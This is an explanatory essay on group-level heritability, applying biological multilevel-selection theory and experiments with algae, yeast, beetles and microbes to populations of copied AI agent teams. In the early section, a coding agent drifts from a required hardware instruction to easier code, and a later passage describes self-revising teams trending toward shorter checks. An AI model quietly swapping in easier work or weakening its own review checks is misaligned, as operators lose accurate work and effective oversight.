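# Heritability of team-level traits in populations of AI agent teams

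## What group-level heritability is and why selection among teams needs it

An *agent team* is a set of AI agents, usually language models with access to tools, that work on shared tasks under assigned roles and coordination rules. People who run such teams can copy the ones that do well, edit the copies and use them elsewhere. *Group-level heritability* is the degree to which differences in a trait among the original teams predict differences in that trait among the teams derived from them. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the groups are colonies of cells or populations of animals. It matters in both fields because choosing the best groups as parents improves the next generation only to the extent that their offspring inherit their advantages.

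*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small team of this sort, made up of AI agents writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. The first agent worked alone and kept drifting from a difficult hardware instruction to easier code. A supervising agent then gave it a partner, the "Disciplinarian", which checked every commit (a saved update to the code), blocked those that avoided the instruction and allowed only one change per commit. The supervisor also started a shared document for discoveries that later runs could use.

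Suppose an engineer at another company copies the files that set up this pair, rewrites the Disciplinarian's orders so that it insists on tests, and starts the pair on payment software. A colleague copies that version and adds a third agent. The later teams' files share much of their text with the first team's, which anyone can check line by line. It takes measurement to find out whether the later teams also behave like the first, for example whether their agents check each other's work as often.

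A *team template* is the set of files that define a team. These files specify the roles, the prompts (standing instructions to each agent), the tools, the protocol for handing work between agents, and the *base model*, the trained language model on which an agent runs. A *deployment* is one running instance of a template in a particular setting. The engineer's template derives from the original pair's, so the engineer's team is an *offspring team* and the original pair is its *parent team*. Both exact copies and heavily edited ones count as offspring. Measuring inheritance requires only a record of which template came from which.

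### The parts of a team

Cao and colleagues write a team configuration as T = (R, Π, M). R is the set of roles, or what each agent is responsible for. Π is how the agents coordinate. They may work in a pipeline, where one agent's output feeds the next, or in parallel on separate branches of the code. M is knowledge management, or how the team stores and shares its experience, for instance in a log where every member adds its findings.

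The template should also include the base model, which this triple omits. A team with the same roles and rules can behave quite differently on a different base model.

In knowledge management, a rule such as "read the shared log before you start" is part of the template, but the log's contents are part of it only if someone copies them along with the rest. Cao and colleagues keep the log and all earlier code in a file system that every later team inherits, so a later team can resemble an earlier one simply because it has read the earlier team's notes.

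A template also doesn't guarantee how a team will behave. One team that Cao and colleagues describe could start a pair of agents to split a job but never did. In biological terms, the template is roughly the genotype and the behaviour of a deployment is the phenotype. Selection acts on the phenotype, because an operator copies a team for what it did.

### Two kinds of selection among groups

Suppose an operator runs ten teams of four agents each and scores the teams every week. She could copy each agent according to its team's score, pool the copies, and draw next week's teams from the pool at random. A team's success is then measured by the number of offspring agents it leaves. Or she could copy whole team templates, so that a successful team leaves several teams built like itself. Biologists call the first method multilevel selection 1 (MLS1, or *first-kind selection*) and the second multilevel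 selection 2 (MLS2, or *second-kind selection*). In *Trait heritability in major transitions*, Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018) take this distinction from Damuth and Heisler and describe MLS1 as selection on properties of the members and MLS2 as selection on properties of the groups.

Counting offspring teams and counting offspring agents can rank the same teams differently. A team that splits into three pairs has three offspring teams and six offspring agents, while a team that grows into a single team of eight has one offspring team and eight offspring agents. If all teams are the same size, the two counts rise and fall together, and the two kinds of selection differ in the trait one follows.

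The pooling operator destroys every team each week, but her selection can still work. Suppose some agents pass useful findings to their teammates and others don't. Teams with more sharers score better, so sharers leave more copies, and their proportion in the pool rises as long as the copies also share. It is enough that offspring agents resemble their parents. New teams don't have to resemble old ones, and because teams are drawn at random from the pool, it is hard to say which old team a new one should be compared with.

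The operator who copies templates depends on a different resemblance, the one between parent teams and their offspring. She gets better teams only if the offspring of good teams are, on average, better than the offspring of poor ones. This is group-level heritability, and without it she can select the best teams repeatedly without improving the teams that follow.

A between-group heritability does turn up in some formulas for first-kind selection, which can cause confusion. Herron and colleagues quote one by the biologist David Queller, in which the change in an average trait is

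ΔḠ = S_b h²_b + S_w h²_w

Here S_b and S_w measure the strength of selection between and within groups, and each h² is the matching heritability. But as Herron and colleagues point out, the formula tracks a trait of the members. The between-group term concerns how much of the difference between group averages members pass on to their offspring, which may end up in any group.

First-kind selection can also be misleading when differences between groups come only from differences between their members. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which an organism's fitness depends only on its own height, not on its group. Groups of tall organisms then do better than groups of short ones, yet most people would say that no group selection is going on. Similarly, if agents built on one base model finish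 more tasks whatever team they are in, teams with more of those agents will score higher, and the operator may credit teamwork that had no effect.

Okasha favours a remedy called contextual analysis, which regresses each member's fitness on its own trait and on its group's average. Under this method, group selection is present only if the group average still helps to predict fitness once the member's own trait is in the equation. Second-kind selection would still work on teams with a strong base model, since whole copies of such a team are strong too. The offspring would then inherit the model, and the team's organisation may have contributed nothing to their strength.

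### The breeder's equation and the parent-offspring slope

The usual conditions for natural selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who stated them in 1970 for entities at any level of organisation. Bourrat (2015), in *How to Read 'Heritability' in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection*, gives a generic version in which the entities in a population vary, the variation leads to differences in fitness, and the variation is heritable. For second-kind selection among agent teams, there must be several teams that differ, the differences must affect how many offspring teams each one leaves, and offspring teams must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. An operator can easily arrange variation and unequal copying with a folder of templates and a scoreboard, but can't simply impose heritability. Cao and colleagues have neither variation nor unequal copying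 in this sense, since they redesign one team at a time and use "no population and no crossover".

Breeders of plants and animals put a number on it with the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average trait of the chosen parents minus the average of all the candidates. R is the response, the change that selection produces in the next generation. Multiplying S by the heritability, written h² by convention, gives R. Okasha writes S more generally as the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which also covers cases where parents leave different numbers of offspring. He distinguishes selection from the response to it. S can be large even when R is zero, because S depends only on which parents reproduce and how much.

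He also warns that the covariance is statistical and need not be causal. Suppose an operator picks teams for their speed, and those teams happen to check each other's work more than the others do. S for checking is then positive even if checking did nothing to make them faster.

The most direct estimate of h² is the *parent-offspring slope*:

h² = cov(Z′, Z) / var(Z)

Z is the trait value of a parent team and Z′ is the average value of its offspring teams. The slope of a straight line fitted to Z′ against Z estimates heritability. In animals with two parents, a slope on one parent captures only half of the inheritance, so geneticists double it. The slope needs no doubling when a template has a single parent. When two templates are merged, the predictor should be the average of the two parents, and the slope again needs no doubling.

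Geneticists also define heritability as the share of the variance in a trait that is due to genes. Bourrat prefers the slope for general use because it applies to any system of inheritance, including culture. That makes it suitable for agent teams, which have no genes. He acknowledges the drawback that parents and offspring in similar surroundings will resemble each other even if nothing passes between them. Teams that serve the same customer as their parent would have this problem.

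An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Five parent teams each produce one offspring team, and the trait is the percentage of code changes that a second agent checks before they are merged. The table shows three ways the offspring might turn out.

| Team | Parent | Offspring: partial inheritance | Offspring: full inheritance plus 3 points | Offspring: no inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
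| A | 20 | 34 | 23 | 39 |
| B | 30 | 37 | 33 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| D | 50 | 47 | 53 | 42 |
| E | 60 | 54 | 63 | 38 |
| Average of all five | 40 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Average of D and E | 55 | 50.5 | 58 | 40 |
| Slope | | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For partial inheritance, the parents deviate from their average by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and their offspring deviate from theirs by −9, −6, 0, 4 and 11. The products of these pairs add up to 180 + 60 + 0 + 40 + 220 = 500, and the squared parent deviations add up to 1,000. Dividing both sums by five gives a covariance of 100 and a variance of 200. The slope is therefore 100/200 = 0.5, which means that two parents that differ by ten points have offspring that differ by five on average.

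Now let the operator keep only the offspring of D and E. Those two parents average 55 against 40 for all five, so S = 15, and the breeder's equation predicts a response of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points. The offspring of D and E average 50.5, while the offspring of all five average 43. The difference is 7.5, as predicted. (Real data would not agree this neatly.)

One can also work backwards to estimate heritability from a selection experiment, as h² = R/S = 7.5/15 = 0.5. This estimate is called *realised heritability*. Herron and colleagues print the formula upside down, as h² = S/R, which would give 2 here and make heritability look highest where selection achieves least. This looks like a typo. Their results don't depend on the formula, because their simulations use the parent-offspring slope.

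### Weak inheritance and biased copying

With partial inheritance, the average rate of checking rose from 40 to 43 even when every parent had exactly one offspring, so selection cannot have caused the rise. Perhaps whoever edited the templates liked careful review, or a newer base model checks more often. A systematic difference between offspring and their parents, apart from any effect of selection, is *transmission bias*. It is easy to confuse with a low slope because in both cases the offspring fail to match their parents. However, a low slope reduces how much selection can change the population, whereas transmission bias shifts the whole population with or without selection.

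The Price equation, named after George Price, makes the separation exact. Bourrat gives it in two forms, the latter of which he takes from Okasha. For teams they read:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Ω, Z) + E_Ω(ΔZ)

ΔZ̄ = h² Cov(Ω, Z) + E(ΔZ)

ΔZ̄ is the total change in the average trait from parents to offspring. Ω is a team's relative fitness, its number of offspring teams divided by the average number. ΔZ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. E(ΔZ) is the unweighted average of ΔZ over all parents, and E_Ω(ΔZ) is the average weighted by fitness, so parents with more offspring count for more.

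In the partial-inheritance case, with only D and E reproducing, the total change is 50.5 − 40 = 10.5 points. The top line splits this into 15 and −4.5. The −4.5 is the average shortfall of the two offspring teams against their own parents (47 against 50, 54 against 60), and it combines the effect of partial inheritance with the bias. The bottom line counts partial inheritance in the selection term and lists bias separately, which gives 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points from selection and 3 points from bias. With full inheritance plus 3 points, the bottom line gives 15 + 3 = 18, and with no inheritance it gives 0 + 0 = 0.

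The bottom line holds exactly only if the scatter of offspring around the fitted line is unrelated to fitness, which is true of these figures by construction. A parent with no offspring has no ΔZ, and Bourrat follows a convention that assigns such a parent the average of the whole offspring population. An experimenter who can easily copy teams can do better by making at least one offspring from every parent, whether or not it wins.

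That precaution matters for realised heritability too. An operator who copies only D and E sees the average rise from 40 to 50.5. If she divides the whole 10.5 by 15, she gets 0.7 and overestimates heritability by two fifths. She needs the average of the unselected offspring, 43, to find out how much of the rise would have happened without selection.

In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank makes a related distinction between biased and unbiased changes during transmission. Copying errors that raise a trait as often as they lower it reduce fidelity but don't shift the average. Biased changes do, and they can shift it in the opposite direction to selection. In the partial-inheritance example, a bias of −7.5 points per round of copying would completely cancel the effect of selection, so the average would stay at 40 even though the operator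 kept picking the teams that check most.

Such a bias could arise within the teams. In Frank's account, competition among a group's members changes what the group passes on, so selection within groups appears as transmission bias at the group level. The more rounds of change occur within a group for each round of selection between groups, the more the within-group process tends to dominate. This can happen in agent teams that rewrite their own prompts or notes while they work. If members revise the instructions a hundred times before anyone copies the team, the offspring teams start from the revised files, and E(ΔZ) includes any trend in the revisions, such as a trend towards shorter checks because they save time.

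### Faithful copies and surviving parents

Agent teams need not have near-perfect heritability, even though software copies exactly. Suppose a hundred teams share the same template and all check 40 per cent of changes. Their offspring also check 40 per cent. The copying is flawless, but var(Z) is zero, so the slope is 0/0 and S is zero whichever teams the operator picks. If chance makes the deployments vary a little, the slope exists but its expected value is zero, because the parents all have the same files.

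Bourrat distinguishes heredity, which concerns an individual and its offspring, from heritability, which is a property of a population. Copying fidelity is a matter of heredity. The table also includes the opposite mismatch, where heritability is high without exact copying. With full inheritance plus 3 points, no offspring team matches its parent, but the slope is 1.

Heritability is a property of a population, so it can change even when the accuracy of copying does not. Suppose that rates of checking vary among teams because their templates differ, with a variance of 100, and because each deployment adds chance variation, also with a variance of 100. If every template is copied perfectly, offspring still inherit only the template part of the variation, so the expected slope is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. If the company then standardises its teams until the variance among templates is 25, the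 slope falls to 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, even though copying is still perfect. In this simple case the slope equals the trait's *repeatability*, the share of its variance that lies between templates rather than between repeated runs of one template. A figure for "the heritability of checking" therefore means little without a description of the teams it came from.

The parent-offspring slope can also mislead when parents survive alongside their offspring. Bourrat discusses a model by the philosopher Earnshaw-Whyte with two types of entity. In each period, type A survives with probability 0.7 and type B with probability 0.3. Every survivor then produces one offspring, which is equally likely to be A or B whatever its parent's type, so the parent-offspring slope is zero. When Bourrat simulated the model starting with equal shares of each type, the share of A still rose to just under two thirds and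 stayed there, because surviving parents kept their type and more of them were A.

Bourrat treats a survivor as its own offspring and splits heritability into a part due to persistence and a part due to reproduction. Templates persist very well because copying one doesn't require deleting it. If a company retires its worst templates and keeps its best, the average quality of its collection will rise for a while even if new templates inherit nothing from their parents. To find out whether good teams have good offspring, one has to compare only the new templates with their parents, without counting retained templates as offspring.

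## Colonies of cells: when a group trait is inherited better than its members' traits

The first multicellular organisms were probably little more than clumps of cells, and biologists have long puzzled over how a clump could pass on traits of its own. Several argued that it couldn't until some later evolutionary change made group traits heritable. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023) argue that heritability can't have begun as a group adaptation, because groups can adapt only if their traits are already heritable. They build on the 2018 model by Herron and colleagues, in which a group of genetically identical cells has heritable traits from the moment it forms. Under most conditions, those traits are more heritable than the traits of its cells.

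### How averaging raises heritability

Herron and colleagues use *Gonium* as an example, a green alga that lives in small colonies of similar cells. In summer it reproduces asexually, so one genotype can produce many colonies, which together make up a clone. The cells of a clone share their genes but differ in size, partly by chance and partly because some colonies float in better light than others.

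The derivation assumes that colonies reproduce clonally, that every colony has the same number of cells, and that the colony's trait is a linear function of the cells' traits, such as their total or average size. Heritability here is the genetic share of the variance in the trait, which in a clonal population is the share due to differences between clones. If a clone stands for a team template, a colony for a deployment and a cell for an agent, this is the same quantity as repeatability.

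The size of any one cell is then a sum of four terms:

y = m + A + B + C

Here m is the overall average, A is the clone's average minus m, B is the colony's average minus its clone's average, and C is the cell's value minus its colony's average. Squaring A, B and C and adding up each one separately over all cells gives three sums of squares.

| Sum of squares | Variation among cells | Counterpart in agent teams |
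|---|---|---|
| SSA | Between clones | Between templates |
| SS(B/A) | Between colonies of the same clone | Between deployments of the same template |
| SS(C/B) | Between cells of the same colony | Between agents in the same deployment |

For a trait of single cells, all three count as variation, and only SSA is genetic:

H²(member) ≈ SSA / (SSA + SS(B/A) + SS(C/B))

For a colony's average, the differences between its own cells drop out, since a colony has only one average:

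H²(group) ≈ SSA / (SSA + SS(B/A))

Strictly, one should count each colony once instead of once per cell, but that divides both sums by the same number and leaves the fraction unchanged. Dividing the group's heritability by the member's gives

H²(group) / H²(member) ≈ (SSA + SS(B/A) + SS(C/B)) / (SSA + SS(B/A))

The numerator can never be smaller than the denominator. The two heritabilities are equal only if SS(C/B) is zero, that is, when all the cells within each colony have the same trait value. The formula is approximate because heritability is a ratio of variances, not sums of squares, but with ten clones of ten colonies each the error is already below one per cent.

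Suppose the three sums are 40, 10 and 50. Cell heritability is then 40/100 = 0.4, and colony heritability is 40/50 = 0.8. The genetic differences are the same in both cases, but half of the variation among cells is noise that cancels out within colonies.

Colonies have twice the heritability of cells, but selecting them produces only about 1.4 times the response, because averages vary less. If the figures are variances, the standard deviation is 10 for cells and about 7.1 for colonies. A breeder who keeps the top fifth in either case has a selection differential proportional to that standard deviation, so the responses are in the proportion 0.4 × 10 = 4 for cells to 0.8 × 7.1 = 5.7 for colonies.

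Group size doesn't appear in the ratio but affects it through SS(B/A). The average of n independent deviations has 1/n the variance of one deviation, so a small colony's average still includes some of its cells' noise. Suppose the variance is 40 between clones, 10 from conditions that affect whole colonies and 50 from independent noise in each cell. In colonies of four, 50/4 = 12.5 of the noise remains and heritability is 40/62.5 = 0.64. In colonies of 32 it is 0.78, and it cannot exceed 0.8 at any colony size. Most of the gain comes with the first few members, which is encouraging for agent teams because many are small.

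### What lowers the heritability of a group

Herron and colleagues used simulations to study traits that are not a simple total or average. They started with ten clones whose average cell sizes were evenly spaced from 1 to 2, let every colony produce two new ones for at least seven generations, and estimated heritability from parent-offspring slopes. Each cell's size varied randomly around its clone's average, and a random multiplier for each colony, representing its environment, scaled all its cells equally. For each trait, they simulated colonies of 32 cells under 1,024 combinations of these two sources of variation.

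Colony volume and diameter were always at least as heritable as cell size. The other two traits, swimming speed and survival under predation, are less directly linked to cell size. Swimming speed falls as cells grow because, in the hydrodynamic model that Herron and colleagues borrowed, larger cells add weight but no thrust. Survival rises steeply once a colony is too wide for the predator to swallow. Both traits were more heritable than cell size over much of the range, though not where colonies' surroundings differed most. For all four traits, the heritability advantage over cell size was greatest when cells varied a lot by chance and surroundings were uniform.

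Surroundings matter so much because they affect all the cells of a colony in the same direction, and averaging can't remove a shared effect. If SS(B/A) in the example rises from 10 to 200, cell heritability falls to 40/290 = 0.14 and colony heritability to 40/240 = 0.17, which removes nearly all of the difference between them. An agent team that works for a bank would differ in much the same way from a copy that works on a hobby project, since every agent in the bank's team faces the bank's rules.

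Variation in group size does more to lower the heritability of a group trait. In another set of simulations, the number of cells in each new colony varied at random around 32. Cell size was as heritable as before, but colony volume became less heritable because a colony could now be large simply by having more cells. With a standard deviation of eight cells, a quarter of the average, the heritability of colony volume could be as low as about 55 per cent of that of cell size. Colony volume was more heritable than cell size only when random variation in cell size, relative to its average, was larger than random variation in cell number, relative to its own.

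The group can also have noise of its own, which doesn't come from any single member. Zamani Dahaj (2021), in *Evolution of Novel Material Properties and the Emergence of Group-Level Heritability*, adds a term for this and writes the ratio in variances:

H²(group) / H²(member) = (σ²_G + σ²_E + σ²_S) / (σ²_G + σ²_E + σ²_ε)

σ²_G is the genetic variance, σ²_E comes from the environment, σ²_S is the noise in single cells and σ²_ε is the noise in the cluster as a whole. The group has the advantage only if σ²_S is larger than σ²_ε. (The thesis prints this inequality backwards in one place and correctly under the matching figure.) The formula treats the cells' noise as averaging out completely. In a group of four, a quarter of it remains, so with a cell noise of 50 the group's own noise would have to stay below 37.5.

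This term is probably small in a clump of algae, but it could be large in an agent team, where one early misunderstanding can mislead every agent.

### Traits that depend on the mix of members

The colonies in these models contain one type of cell. Bourrat (2019), in *Evolutionary transitions in heritability and individuality*, models groups that contain two types, A and a, and can have several parents. Members copy themselves perfectly, and the model includes no noise. In each generation the old groups dissolve and their members' offspring form new groups of the same size.

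How they do so depends on what Bourrat calls population structure, which he measures with an index:

f = (n_k − 1) / (n − 1)

n is the size of a group and n_k is how many of its members come from any one parent group. If f = 0, every member comes from a different parent group, as if someone had shuffled the whole population. If f = 1, all of them come from the same one.

For an additive trait, such as the proportion of A in the group, f makes no difference. In shuffled groups of four, each parent group contributes one member, so the slope on a single parent is 1/4. Multiplying by the four parents gives a heritability of 1, the same as for the members' own trait.

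The result changes when the trait depends on a combination of members. Bourrat supposes that a group has the trait only if exactly half of its members are A. The coder and the Disciplinarian from Cao and colleagues illustrate this for groups of two, because the pair needs one member to write code and the other to check it.

Now suppose an operator pools the agents from many pairs and draws new pairs at random, and that half of the agents in the pool are Disciplinarians. An agent has an even chance of getting a partner of the other type, whether it came from a mixed pair or a pair of coders. Half of all new pairs are therefore mixed whatever their parents were like, so heritability is zero even though every agent copies itself perfectly, and an operator who chose agents only from mixed pairs would gain nothing.

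With other proportions in the pool, the answer is different. Bourrat's formulas give these heritabilities:

| Share of type A | Pairs, shuffled (f = 0) | Groups of four, shuffled (f = 0) | Groups of four, one parent each (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1 |

In shuffled groups of four, heritability is also low when one type is very rare, because two members of that type are rarely in the same group and almost every new group lacks the trait. Bourrat sees this instability as an obstacle to adaptation. A helpful combination might respond well to selection for a while, but selection changes the proportions of the two types, which changes the heritability that the response depends on.

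More structure reduces the problem. If each new group of four takes two members from each of two parent groups (f = 1/3), heritability at equal proportions rises from zero to 0.13. With a single parent group, heritability is 1 at every proportion because the combination passes on intact, in effect as a single inherited unit.

### Why the two models give different answers

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each model leaves out. Bourrat's model has no noise in members' traits, so averaging removes none, and an additive trait is equally heritable in groups and members. Herron and colleagues find the same equality when they set the noise among cells to zero. In their model, each colony has one parent (f = 1 in Bourrat's terms), and cells don't move between colonies. The low heritabilities in Bourrat's shuffled groups therefore can't arise, even for traits such as swimming speed that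 depend on cell size in a complicated way.

Bourrat and Herron and colleagues still seem to disagree about members with independent noise, but each is right about their own groups, which differ in how similar their members are. Bourrat says, without printing the proof, that such noise lowers the heritabilities of the group and its members below 1 but leaves them equal for an additive trait. Herron and colleagues say the group's heritability should be higher than its members'.

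Suppose members vary with a heritable variance of 40 and a noise variance of 60, so their heritability is 0.4. In a clonal group of four, all members have the same heritable value, so averaging leaves the heritable variance at 40 but reduces the noise variance to 15. The group's heritability is then 40/55 = 0.73. If the four members are instead a random sample of types, their heritable differences partly cancel too. The heritable variance falls to 10 and the noise variance to 15, so the group's heritability is 10/25 = 0.4, the same as its members'. This is true even if the mixed group is then copied whole. Faithful copying preserves the combination of types, but averaging makes the group's trait more heritable than its members' only if the members are alike in what they inherit.

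### Measurements in clusters of yeast

Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues tested the argument on snowflake yeast, a laboratory strain that forms branching clusters because it lacks a gene that daughter cells need to separate from their mothers. A cluster grows until the stress from crowding breaks it in two. Longer cells crowd each other less, so they should form larger clusters. The cell-level trait was therefore the ratio of a cell's length to its width, and the group trait was the number of cells in a cluster just before it broke.

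They compared four genotypes: the original strain and three mutants, each missing one gene that regulates cell division. The cells' average length-to-width ratios were 1.26, 1.41, 1.49 and 2.02. For each genotype, they measured 50 cells and filmed 50 clusters until they broke, then calculated the number of cells in each cluster from its volume, cell size and packing density. Cluster size rose almost linearly with the cells' length-to-width ratio (r² = 0.96), though four genotypes are a weak test of linearity. On the fitted line, the roundest cells form clusters of about 700 cells and the most elongated form clusters of about 2,600. A physical simulation of growing clusters also gave a nearly straight line across more closely spaced cell shapes.

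The team then assembled populations of 1,000 on a computer by sampling from these measurements. They combined three genotypes at a time in every proportion, with each genotype making up between 2.5 and 95 per cent of the population. In nearly all of these populations, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, even though the mutations acted on cell shape. The researchers measured only cells that had divided once, which excluded variation due to age and, if anything, made cell shape appear more heritable.

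This is good evidence that real clusters average out their cells' noise, and that they do so without further evolution, because the strains differed only by the deleted genes. It is weaker evidence about inheritance from parent to offspring, because the study estimated heritability from how consistent each genotype was across clusters and didn't match individual parent clusters with their own offspring. The two measures differ little for yeast that reproduces by division, but they would differ more for agent teams, whose templates people edit between generations.

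Bourrat, who signed his review of *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, accepted that clusters vary less than cells but questioned what the comparison means. He argued that measuring a whole cluster absorbs variation that counts as non-genetic when one measures single cells. He thought cells and clusters should have equal heritability if the same information were used at both levels, and suggested describing the result as a difference between within-cluster and between-cluster heritability. He was also puzzled by the separate noise term for clusters, since such noise should come from the environment or the cells. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues reply in the article that equality requires idealised conditions, and that chance variation is common even among genetically identical organisms in carefully controlled environments.

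The objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether groups have an inheritance beyond that of their members, but it matters less to a breeder who selects whole clusters and needs only offspring clusters to resemble their parents, whatever the reason.

### When agent teams would gain from averaging

An agent team gains from averaging only if it resembles a *Gonium* colony closely enough. The closest match would be a team of, say, ten reviewers with the same base model and prompt. A change to the prompt shifts all ten in the same direction, while their chance differences in any one week mostly cancel. The average share of faults they catch should then be more repeatable, and so more heritable, than any one reviewer's share.

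A team whose planner, coder and tester have separately written prompts is more like one of Bourrat's mixed groups. One template might have a cautious planner and a careless tester, and another the reverse, so averaging over each team would cancel the differences between templates along with the noise. Copying the whole template would still pass on the combination of traits. But we would have no reason to expect the team's average to be more heritable than its agents' traits, unless the templates also differed in something that all their agents share, such as the base model.

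The members' noise must also be independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and allows for teams that reach a ceiling beyond which more agents add none. The same arithmetic limits heritability. In the earlier example with groups of four, averaging independent noise reduced its variance from 50 to 12.5 and gave a heritability of 0.64. If the noise in any two members has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 31.25 and heritability is 0.49. Heritability would not rise above 0.53 no matter how many members were added.

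Errors that team members share reduce the heritability of the team's trait when they occur in one deployment but not in the next. For example, one agent may post a wrong assumption that the others adopt. A mistake that agents on the same base model make in every deployment doesn't reduce heritability, because it belongs to the template and its copies inherit it.

The trait also has to be additive. Total spending on computation is additive by definition. The team's answer is roughly additive on what *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) calls compensatory tasks, where the output is the average of the members' estimates. Overall performance usually isn't additive. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the gains from adding agents are neither linear nor guaranteed, and depend on how the agents differ and how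 they coordinate.

Compromise between members may bring some teams closer to the additive case. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models tended to compromise between their members' views instead of following the best-informed one. They underperformed by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent even when the expert had been identified, and the problem grew with team size. If such a compromise works roughly like an average, the team's answers could be more repeatable than those of a team that only sometimes finds its expert. The answers would also be worse, so high heritability is not a sign of a good team.

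Finally, team size should be stable from one deployment of a template to the next. A template that always starts four agents meets this condition, while one that lets a coordinating agent start any number of helpers may not. How much an unstable size reduces heritability depends on the trait. The total number of tests that a team writes will vary with the number of helpers, but the proportion of changes that it checks need not. Differences in size that the templates specify, however, add to the heritable variation between teams, since a copy of a ten-agent template also starts ten agents.

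## Laboratory selection on whole populations and communities

A *Gonium* colony or a yeast cluster consists of nearly identical cells, which explains why its offspring resemble it. Most groups are more mixed. The beetles in a jar of flour or the microbes in a pot of soil differ from one another and compete, and only some of them found the next group. Since the 1970s, biologists have selected such groups for a group-level trait, let them found new groups and measured whether the trait changed. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, by Marín, Clark and colleagues, counts 280 empirical studies of selection at more than one level from 1976 to 2024. Of these, 180 are laboratory experiments, but only 13 of the 280 concern communities of several species.

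### Flour beetles

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected populations of the red flour beetle for their number of adults. He founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. To select for large populations, he divided the largest one into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, then did the same with the next largest, until he had 48 new populations. In another set, he selected for small populations by starting with the smallest instead. In the control set, every population founded exactly one successor, so selection could act only among the beetles within each population.

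The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Flour beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae, for example, which can benefit the cannibal while shrinking the population. In the Price equation, this is a strong negative transmission bias. Selection among populations nevertheless had a large effect within three or four generations, and the selected populations at times differed from the controls by over 200 per cent. Without the controls, selection would have appeared to have no effect in a line that stayed the same size.

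Wade traced part of the difference to changes in fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism. The number of beetles that survive in a jar therefore depends partly on what they do to each other, which may explain the fast response. Goodnight (2000), in *Heritability at the ecosystem level*, notes that group selection has produced faster responses than theory predicted. The older theory mostly added up the effects of genes on their own carriers. A beetle that leaves eggs alone gains little when a breeder selects individuals by their number of offspring, because most of the eggs it spares belong to other beetles, but selecting whole populations favors this restraint.

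### Two species in one jar

Goodnight had already tested the role of interactions in 1990, using communities of two flour beetle species. He selected communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species, and founded each new community with beetles of both species from a single parent community. The communities responded to selection, but the response disappeared when he separated the species and measured each alone, so it depended on how the species affected each other.

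Whitham (2003) quotes Goodnight's conclusion from this work that interactions are heritable at the community level if they are "passed intact" from parent to offspring community. An experimenter could run the same test on agent teams by pairing the reviewer from an improved team with a coder from an unselected one. If the improvement vanished, it would have depended on how the improved team's reviewer and coder prompts worked together, so copying either prompt alone would not pass it on.

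### Soil and pond water

Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial ecosystem selection*, extended selection from two species to whole ecosystems. They grew plants in pots of soil and started each new round with soil from the pots that had either the heaviest or the lightest plants. They also selected small pond-water ecosystems for high or low pH. They concluded that some of the variation between ecosystems was heritable, even though each began with thousands of species and millions of individuals.

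Selection for heavier plants raised their mass by only about 10 per cent, and the average swung widely from one round to the next. Xie, Yuan and Shou (2019), in *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success*, point out that in some community experiments the trait failed to improve despite selection, or improved without it. Chang, Vila and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering complex communities by directed evolution*, describe the results of ecosystem selection as "uneven and generally modest success".

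Swenson and colleagues also pooled the selected communities before dividing them among new pots. Every new pot in a line therefore had the same parents, so the researchers could not compare individual parents with their offspring. Evidence of heritability had to come from differences between whole lines.

Even a close match between parents and offspring doesn't guarantee a response to selection. *Effects of microbial evolution dominate those of experimental host-mediated indirect selection* reports an attempt to make fruit flies mature sooner by passing on microbes from the fastest-maturing groups. Without selection, the correlation between parental and offspring averages was 0.92. Choosing the top third gave an average selection differential of 6.8 hours per cycle, so by the breeder's equation, four cycles might bring maturity forward by more than a day. The flies matured several hours earlier,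 but so did flies in a control line that received microbes from groups chosen at random.

The experimenters concluded that the microbes' own evolution had outweighed the imposed selection. But if that evolution had changed the microbes by the same amount everywhere, the selected line should still have moved ahead of the control. Either the correlation overstated how much of the advantage the microbes could pass on, or changes during each cycle erased the advantage.

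### How offspring communities lose their resemblance

Xie and colleagues simulated a much simpler community, with two species of microbe, to find out why selection stalls. Helpers digest farm waste and release a by-product that Manufacturers need in order to grow. Manufacturers put a fraction, f_P, of their potential growth into a product the breeder wants, and use the rest to multiply. A new community starts with about 100 units of cell mass and doubles about six times. The breeder then measures the total product in each of 100 communities. She divides the best one into 60 or 70 new communities and fills the remaining places from the runner-up.

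The community makes the most product when f_P is 0.41. The simulations started below that value, and selection within each community pushed f_P down further, because Manufacturers that make less product grow faster. Production fell to zero when communities were chosen at random. Choosing the most productive communities prevented this collapse but barely increased production.

The trouble starts with sampling. A breeder who tries to pipette 100 cells may get anywhere from 70 to 130. The mix of species varies too. If a share p of the parent's cells are Manufacturers, the standard deviation of their share in a sample of n cells is

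√(p(1 − p)/n)

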